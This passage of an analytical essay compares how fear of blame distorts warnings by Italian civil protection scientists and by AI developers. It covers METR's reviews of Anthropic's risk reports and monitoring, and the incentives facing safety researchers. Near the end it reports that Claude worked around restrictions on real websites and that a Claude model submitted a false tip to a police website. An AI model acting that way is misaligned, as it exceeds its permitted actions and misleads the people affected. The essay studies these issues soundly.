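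The number of alerts is better evidence. If officials had issued 1.6 alerts per downpour in 2009, as they did in 2006, they would have issued about 73 instead of 131. They probably did become quicker to warn, perhaps because they feared prosecution. But the alert system had only begun in September 2005, and regional offices may still have been learning how to use it. Altamura and colleagues acknowledge that four years of data are too few for a robust result. Italy's civil protection department, whose staff were the potential defendants, also helped to fund their work.

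Officials were supposed to use their judgement when forecast rain exceeded a set level, but they reportedly issued alerts automatically more and more often, a change that would be hard to explain by the weather. An automatic rule gives officials a defence in court, because they can say they followed the required procedure. But officials who follow it no longer use information that might show an alert to be unnecessary.

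### The night in Garfagnana

The best-known example of a defensive warning after the L'Aquila verdict comes from Garfagnana, a mountainous area of Tuscany. At 9 p.m. on 31 January 2013, about three months after the convictions, the Civil Protection Department warned the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana that strong tremors were possible. At 10:19 p.m. the mayor advised residents on Twitter to "sleep away from home", then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Twenty minutes after the tweet, the mayor of nearby Barga invited people in tall or unsafe buildings to leave (times from the local news site barganews, 2013). Thousands of people were advised to sleep in cars or school buildings, and hospitals and care homes moved their patients out, but no earthquake came.

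Franco Gabrielli, who then led the department, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, told the BBC that scientists were now protecting themselves (*Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, 2013). If the risk lay between zero and 40%, she said, they would report 40% even if they thought it was closer to zero. She blamed "the very fact they were put on trial" more than the verdict.

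This is the misreporting that the penalty formula predicts. A scientist who believed 5% and reported 40% would be acting as if critics punished misses about 13 times as harshly as false alarms. But Maffini was giving an illustration, not describing an actual estimate. She also worked for the department that had passed on the warning, so she had a reason to blame the scientists. Her department stressed afterwards that the mayors had made the decision to evacuate.

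Stefano Gresta, president of the national geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had a big impact. He thought the main problem that night was how officials passed the scientists' message between levels of government. The BBC traced the escalation to a single tweet. Officials also had a physical reason to worry, since an earthquake of magnitude 4.9 had hit the area six days earlier, according to Earthquake Track's *4.9 magnitude earthquake 3 km from Castiglione di Garfagnana, Tuscany, Italy* (2013), and one of magnitude 6.5 had struck in 1920.

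Still, the BBC reported that local people and authorities had never panicked like this before. Each person in the chain had more to lose from staying quiet than from passing on the warning. A mayor who received an official warning at 9 p.m. and did nothing would have been in serious legal trouble if the town had collapsed at midnight. Even if every scientist had reported the risk honestly, the mayor would have had a strong reason to evacuate. Garfagnana is therefore better evidence that mayors acted defensively than that scientists did. It's also only one night, and we can't measure how much the threshold for evacuation moved without knowing how many similar tremors led to no evacuation before and after the verdict.

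### Resignation, silence and disclaimers

Unlike a mayor, who remains responsible for a town during an emergency, a scientist can stop giving advice. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who led the Major Risks Commission in 2012, resigned straight after the convictions, as did many other members, according to *about the L'Aquila trial*, a statement circulated on a mailing list. The statement also warned that scientists would now want legal protection before speaking in public. Maiani said it was impossible to advise the state under "this crazy judicial and media pressure", barganews reported. Ian Main, a seismologist in Edinburgh, told Scientific American that the possibility of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion".

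The resignations are real behaviour, unlike the answers in most of the experiments on reticence, but they were also a protest, made when scientists around the world were angry about the verdict. Showing that liability silences experts would require evidence that Italy later found it harder to recruit advisers, or that their advice became less informative. Main's claim and the mailing-list statement were predictions, not reports of what had happened.

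Bretton and colleagues use a classification by the political scientist Christopher Hood to describe how institutions avoid blame. "Abstinence" means refusing to provide the service that attracts blame, as the commission's members did when they resigned. "Protocolisation" means strictly following set procedures, as Italian officials did when they issued alerts automatically. "Individualisation" means moving the blame to someone else. Their example is Montserrat, where the volcano's scientific advisers added a disclaimer to their reports saying that the government was responsible for its own decisions. Other researchers found signs in those reports that the scientists had been anxious about liability since about 2002, years before L'Aquila.

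A disclaimer doesn't necessarily distort a warning, since an adviser who feels protected may be more willing to give an honest probability. Volcanologists also generally agree that officials should decide when to evacuate. The danger is that scientists stop caring how officials use their estimates.

The final L'Aquila ruling may have encouraged this. Judge Billi had expected scientists to correct officials who misled the public, but the higher courts held that only the Department of Civil Protection was responsible for public statements. Even before the appeal, Gresta said that a scientist's role must be "exclusively limited to our results and interpretations". The acquittals removed a reason for scientists to exaggerate danger. However, an Italian seismologist who hears an official say "there is no danger" now faces little legal risk from staying quiet, and could be blamed if a public correction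 caused a panic.

### Whether courts punish false alarms

None of these cases ended with a conviction for a false alarm. The closest example in L'Aquila was the police complaint against Giuliani, which the authorities made before anybody knew whether he was right. In Italy, raising a false alarm with the authorities is an offence punishable by up to six months' detention, whereas the L'Aquila defendants were initially sentenced to six years. Prosecutors in the Mediterranean have come close to bringing charges after false tsunami alarms, so forecasters can't assume they are safe, but a miss plainly carries a much greater legal risk.

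The law of homicide explains much of the imbalance between misses and false alarms. A miss can leave identifiable victims, whose relatives can ask a prosecutor to find out who was responsible. A false alarm usually disrupts the lives of thousands of people and causes them to lose wages. An evacuation can also kill frail patients, but no one died in Guadeloupe.

Judges also tend to accept expensive precautions as lawful, but in France people who lose money because of them can sometimes claim compensation. In July 2007 the Conseil d'État ruled on a campsite at Port-Vendres that the prefect had permanently closed because of the risk of floods. *La responsabilité sans faute de la commune* (AJDA, 2007) explains that the owner could claim compensation without proving fault, provided the loss was serious and went beyond the normal risks of the business. The state therefore bears some of the cost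 of caution, but an official who closes a campsite unnecessarily still risks far less than one who leaves it open before a fatal flood.

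## Whether AI developers overstate or understate danger

Unlike weather services and volcano observatories, companies that develop advanced AI sell what they warn about. Before a release, they are often the only ones who have tested their systems thoroughly. Critics accuse them of both overstating and understating the danger, sometimes citing the same document.

### The two charges

People who think developers understate danger point to the consequences of admitting it. A company that calls its own model dangerous gives regulators a reason to act, plaintiffs something to quote and customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Its own safety policy may also require it to delay a release while competitors go ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it wanted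 to sound like a normal business. An S-1 is the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly in its filing, and mostly treated the problem of AI systems pursuing unintended goals as routine engineering.

The opposite charge is that developers overstate danger because it is good for business. Saying that a model might help someone build a weapon implies that it is very capable, and rules written to contain it will burden small rivals more than a company with a large legal department. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief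 AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that governments would regulate freely downloadable models out of existence. Both men had interests of their own. Sacks is a technology investor and opposed state regulation of AI, and Meta published downloadable models.

Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan (2026) reacted to Anthropic's S-1 quite differently from Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, she calls it "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that conceal their objectives, and an AI disaster so costly that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

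Securities law explains some of that length. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company whose S-1 contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact, and they need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. An unnecessary warning gives them very little to sue over. Because the law penalizes omissions more than unnecessary warnings, companies outside AI also publish long lists of risks. Regulators don't vouch for these lists, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

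The law rewards a company for mentioning a risk, but it doesn't require the company to state a probability. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A statement that AI "could" pose existential risks is consistent with that range, but also with a chance of one in a million. Nolan and Mowshowitz can therefore both be right, because the S-1 is alarming for an S-1 but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate.

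### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

The best test of the two charges is a private estimate that Anthropic described publicly. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress leaves people less time to notice and fix problems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the rule. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling each researcher's productivity does not count, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for a training run.

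In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim to investors. Anthropic had also written a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, says the company's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

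METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

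The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty. For METR's longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In its main analysis, a combined score from many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. With errors that large, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a nearly even chance that the true figure was above 2. A fair summary in August would have been "probably not yet" rather than "not yet", which was too definite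 and erred on the side of reassurance.

An honest mistake could explain a low estimate, but not why the doubt appeared in only one of the report's two versions. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Both guessed lower than Anthropic, though neither had a product to protect.

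Commercial secrecy may be another reason. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold training data and forecasts, but a weaker reason to withhold the sentence about plausibly exceeding two, because a rival would have learned almost nothing from it about how to go faster.

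Anthropic wrote the threshold, measured itself against it and announced the result, so it had some reason to conclude that it had not crossed the line, much as an agency with a target for false alarms has a reason to issue fewer warnings. But crossing it would not have burdened the company much. Zinner lists the measures Anthropic plans to take in that event: recording all critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, doing more security research and publishing risk reports for outside review. None of these requires Anthropic to stop training models, and the company says it cannot, on its own, follow the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

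METR's other reviews reached similar conclusions to its November one. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which had concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff (16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*), and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing examples withheld from the public,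 they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

In three reviews, METR never overturned Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but each time it found the public argument more reassuring than the evidence allowed. This supports a mild version of the charge that AI developers understate danger. METR presumably would not have endorsed the conclusion if it had found that Anthropic had hidden a serious danger.

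The August report also contains admissions that do not fit a company intent on reassurance. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed at the time, in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst.

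### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic changed its position in the S-1 in November. On 26 October it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it amended this to admit that it had "in the past not identified" one in time, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

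The two November statements are consistent because the policy covers expected progress as well as observed progress. Including expected progress makes sense, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waits for them will act late.

People who think AI developers overstate danger can point out that the S-1 was written for investors. Mowshowitz reads it as a plan to use AI to build better AI, along with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who has accepted that plan would take news that research is about to double in speed as a sign of success. The sentence announcing this works as both a warning and a sales pitch, and we can't tell from its wording which the company intended.

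The dates fit other explanations at least as well. METR published its two reports on 5 November, five days before the final amendment, and had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic's staff since August. The law may also have required the change. In cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A lawyer who knew those rulings would want "may not identify" changed to "in the past not identified", and would not keep "may imminently meet" once the company believed it had met the threshold.

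The same law makes the statement more credible than a blog post would be, because investors could also sue if Anthropic exaggerated its progress and the share price later collapsed. Acceleration is one of the few risks in the S-1 that is legally dangerous both to overstate and to understate, so the penalties for the two errors may be closer to balanced here than anywhere else in the document.

Blame for misses and blame for false alarms are balanced only if somebody can tell whether a statement was wrong. Like an analyst's "serious possibility", Anthropic's declaration sounds definite but is very hard to score. The company did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or by when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. If progress in 2027 is 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic can still maintain that its expectation was reasonable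 in November 2026.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind gave a calmer account in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model's documentation lists both of DeepMind's thresholds for automated research as not reached.

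In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

DeepMind described AI's role as smaller to safety reviewers than to the public, but the two accounts can be reconciled, so they don't necessarily show that the company understated danger to reviewers or overstated AI's power to the public. DeepMind released several models in the weeks between the accounts, so the facts may have changed. The accounts also answer slightly different questions. If research gets harder every year, AI could supply much of this year's progress while the overall rate stays level, because without AI the rate would have fallen. Anthropic's policy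 accounts for this by comparing the actual pace with the pace it would expect without AI. A company that measures only whether progress on its own index has sped up will miss this contribution.

METR, an outside evaluator, published a comparison of Anthropic's private and public figures, but no outside evaluator has done the same for DeepMind. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Anthropic understates more than DeepMind because METR caught it doing so. When a company opens its records, its discrepancies become public, which gives other companies a reason to keep theirs closed.

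### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

The charge that developers overstate danger is most plausible when a company raises an alarm without firm evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier model had needed, under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3. The protections were meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

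*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Half could use AI models, and the rest could use the internet. They attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what people worried about AI would expect.

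A sceptic can fairly cite this against confident claims that the chatbots of 2025 would turn amateurs into bioweapon makers, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If AI had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have produced a significant result only about a quarter of the time, by the usual approximation. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for instance, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a handicap) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

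The trial was also limited to novices, and an expert who is missing one skill might gain more. It tested models from the middle of 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as capable enough to help with known types of chemical or biological weapon, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A company that exaggerated danger to advertise its power could have claimed that Mythos 5.2 had reached that threshold too.

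Even a much larger null result would not prove that the precautions of 2025 were a mistake. Neither company could have consulted a trial that had not finished, and judging their decisions by its result would be outcome bias. The companies also needed to rule out even a very small chance of an attack. Suppose an attack that the safeguards would have prevented is a thousand times as bad as the nuisance of running them for a year. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance of such an attack that year is above 1 in 1,000, and no trial with 153 people can show that a risk is below that level.

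This is the smoke detector principle, with its usual weakness. "We cannot rule it out" is true of nearly everything, so the argument depends on the precaution imposing little burden. The burden of Anthropic's filters was fairly small. They covered a narrow set of topics, most customers never encountered them, and the company launched the model the same day. The same reasoning would be much harder to defend for a precaution that stopped a release for a year.

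The safeguards' low cost also makes them weaker evidence that a company believes its own warnings. Delaying a profitable product would demonstrate that belief, but a company that adds a filter and issues a press release might be doing either of the things its critics suspect. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers doesn't settle whether the company is sincere. Its failure to check the filters more often suggests it wasn't truly frightened of bioweapons, but its disclosure of the lapse suggests it wanted to do more than look careful.

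### The price of speaking

Warning about AI's dangers can expose developers to lawsuits, which suggests that it is not purely profitable. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

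Antitrust law prohibits agreements rather than opinions, so the subscribers will have to show more than several executives saying similar things in public. Companies can say "AI is dangerous" with little antitrust risk, but the suit could still make them wary of saying "We should all slow down", which is riskier and, if the danger is real, more useful. As Mowshowitz describes the S-1, Anthropic will not slow down alone and holds that most of the measures it favours make sense only across the industry. Antitrust law makes industry-wide measures the hardest to arrange.

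On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued from the opposite side. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. This fits the understatement theory, which predicts that honest estimates chief executives give in interviews will be quoted in legal complaints.

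The two suits give leaders an obvious reason to express no alarm, though silence would have given only partial protection. The first set of plaintiffs objects to companies that seemed ready to act together on their warnings, and the second to companies that carried on despite them. But Public Citizen's defendants include Meta, whose leaders have talked far less about catastrophe than Anthropic's. Large companies face many lawsuits, and neither of these has produced a judgment, so the damage so far is limited to legal fees and bad publicity.

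Politics can do greater harm to a company known for caution. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company told investors that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. The government was punishing a refusal, not a warning, so the case is weak evidence on whether admitting danger hurts a company, but it is evidence against the idea that a reputation for caution reliably wins favour with regulators.

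Anthropic also harmed its own interests by reporting something it could probably have kept quiet. On 9 October, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

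The worst publicity concerned a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. Fortune covered the story in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

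The police complained that the report came late, and such criticism should push companies to disclose incidents sooner. But the alternative was probably no report at all. The tip was sitting in a spam folder, and without Anthropic's disclosure the police might never have learned where it came from. A rival company's lawyer could conclude from this that the safest policy is not to search the logs. But a company that hides such an incident risks far worse publicity if an employee tells a journalist, so the protection it gets from silence depends partly on how free its staff are to speak.

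### Evidence that would separate the charges

The two charges often concern different dangers, so they conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is about what AI in general might do to humanity over an unspecified period. The "low" in Anthropic's risk report is about what its present models might do now. A company could exaggerate the first danger because doing so makes its work sound momentous and blames nobody in particular. It could also play down the second because acknowledging it might delay a product or lose a customer. But a company could sincerely hold both views. A fair test of either charge would therefore compare statements about the same system over the same period.

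The most direct test is to compare developers' private estimates of danger with their public ones, as METR has done for Anthropic's risk reports. Where it found discrepancies, the public estimates were more reassuring. But we would most expect understatement in risk reports, because they can trigger a company's own rules. Nobody has published the same comparison for announcements of precautionary safeguards or for executives' speeches, where we would expect exaggeration. If the private estimates behind those were lower than the public ones, Sacks and LeCun would have a much better case than they have made so far.

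A researcher could also compare everything a company tells different audiences about one fact in the same month. If fear of blame drives the wording, the company should give regulators a calmer account than it gives engineers in private. If salesmanship drives it, investors should get the most dramatic account. DeepMind's statements of October and November are weak evidence of such a pattern, because there are only two and they were made weeks apart.

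Decisions that hurt a company's business are more informative than its statements. The understatement theory predicts that companies will judge their models to be just under a threshold whenever crossing it would delay a release, and over it only when crossing has little effect on their business. Anthropic's record fits this prediction well, since it declared its research threshold met when doing so required no pause. But one case isn't enough to tell that motive from an honest reading of new data. A company that declared a threshold crossed, postponed a lucrative model and lost customers to a rival because of the delay would provide strong evidence against the charges of both overstatement and understatement.

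The remaining test is calibration, which would require companies to make numerical forecasts. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of how a future model would score. If it lodged such forecasts with an outsider and published them after the model's release, a few dozen would be enough to show whether it habitually overestimates or underestimates its systems' capabilities. Capability forecasts are only part of the question, because a company might predict test scores accurately and still misjudge the harm that follows. But they can be checked every few months, without waiting for a catastrophe.

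## Careers, funding and reputation among AI researchers and safety advocates

AI companies issue their warnings through lawyers and press offices, but many of the best-known warnings about AI come from individuals, including professors, campaigners and employees who have just resigned. What they say can help or damage their careers.

### Andrew Ng on the rewards for alarm

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, thinks there are incentives to predict doom. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, he writes that frightening predictions are an easy way to get attention. They also let a founder or politician pose as a saviour, and may create customers for firms that sell help with compliance. He also lists commercial motives that critics attribute to AI developers, such as impressing investors and burdening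 rivals with rules. Most of these rewards go to companies, but book sales and speaking fees could also tempt individuals.

Ng also says he has seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and gradually become more alarmist. Once they have taken a public position, they feel bound to stay consistent with it. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who have convinced themselves of a high estimate of the risk will give the same estimate in private.

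Ng offers his own observations rather than data, and he concedes that any one person's motives are hard to guess. In a later letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he says he respects people who sincerely worry about extinction, but he objects to organizations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He cites a British study that found warnings of extinction had largely failed to persuade people, while warnings about environmental damage and AI in warfare did better. That result is awkward for his earlier argument, because an advocate who cared only about influence would have stopped talking about extinction.

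In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and more than 100 million people or accounts viewed his post within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. Attention can reward a public resignation, but the audiences for these similar posts differed by as much as a hundredfold, so anyone who gave up a good job in the hope of fame could not count on getting it.

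### What warners stand to lose

The usual reply to Ng is that nobody would choose safety research to get rich, because making AI more capable pays far better. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, give this some support. Several of the AI and biotechnology researchers they interviewed said technical work paid best in their fields. One described a "brain drain" of technically trained people who try policy work in Washington, then go back to research in California for the salary.

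This reply applies more to some people than to others. Safety researchers at large AI companies also do technical work and earn high salaries for it. Those who move to a university, a charity or the government are the ones who make a sacrifice. The right comparison is with the best job a person could actually get. A campaigner who could never have worked as an AI engineer doesn't give up an engineer's salary by campaigning. Her job may also depend on donors continuing to think the danger is serious.

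Dependence on funding gives researchers a reason to hold back warnings. A researcher who says that catastrophe is likely and that her institute needs money sounds like a fundraiser, even if both statements are true. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article that quoted an anonymous colleague calling the philosopher Nick Bostrom a "professional scare monger". Etzioni later apologized for including the insult, but other researchers had already seen that speaking up could expose them to public ridicule.

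Ridicule has continued even as the warnings have spread. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes an audience laughing when he asked at a book talk why campaigners against data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other. He thinks the warners' calm manner makes them hard to believe, because most people who expected to die next year would not write a carefully qualified post about it. He thinks protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates are easier to believe but seem "a little bit mad".

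A forecaster who cared only about avoiding blame would never warn of extinction. Such a forecaster would warn only when the probability of disaster exceeded F/(F + M), where F is the penalty for a false alarm and M is the penalty for a miss. If a miss kills everyone, nobody is left to blame the forecaster, so M falls to zero and the threshold rises to 100%. Real forecasters also want to stay alive, and many possible AI disasters would leave plenty of survivors to hold inquiries. But fear of blame for a miss, which seems to have made Italian officials quicker to issue flood alerts, is weakest for the worst outcomes.

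### Contracts, shares and open letters

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and already famous, so leaving was easier for him than for a researcher with a mortgage. At the time he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports. Catastrophe and extinction are different, so we can't compare the numbers exactly. Ng's gradual process would predict that three years of attention would push Hinton's estimate up, but that does not seem to have happened.

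Employees who leave an AI company may risk losing money if they want to stay free to criticize it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise never to criticize the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in the company's behaviour, refused to sign although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and would not enforce the agreements.

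*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a proposal published soon afterwards, says the terms had prevented hundreds of former employees from criticizing the company. It asked those who were free to speak to say so publicly, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because a contract required it. The same uncertainty makes it hard to measure how much criticism the agreements suppressed, since some of those former employees probably had none to make.

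In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and to create a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

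Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI #8*, discusses a case that might have worried them. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him after he sent its board a memo about poor security. The company accused him of leaking information, which he says was not confidential. This account is mainly his. He published a long essay predicting very rapid progress in AI, then started an investment fund that managed more than $1 billion by 2025. His career illustrates both the punishment that people who give warnings fear and the investor interest that Ng describes.

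By July 2026, far more people were willing to sign. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down if necessary. Such a cascade is what we would expect from Caviola's experiments, in which people were more willing to warn of an unlikely catastrophe once others had done so. But the 2026 letter also took less courage to sign, because it appealed to the government and had the support of senior executives, whereas the 2024 letter criticized the signers' own employers.

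Shares in AI companies give employees a further reason to be careful about what they say. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it as a trillion-dollar company that is losing allies in the safety movement. An employee whose savings are in Anthropic stock would lose money if an alarming statement led to a ban on its products. Yet in the weeks before the company filed to sell shares, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two colleagues backed Coxon's account under their own names. Their shares evidently did not silence them, though these examples leave out colleagues who decided to say nothing.

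### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to AI safety work and gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, has said this money bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. The organization told Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and funds work on the benefits of science and technology.

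Some AI safety funding pays for publicity. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangers from AI, has funded 30 projects by video-makers and others. It says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Some of the videos avoid the direst forecasts. The opposing side also has funding, and includes political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI that call safety advocates "doomers".

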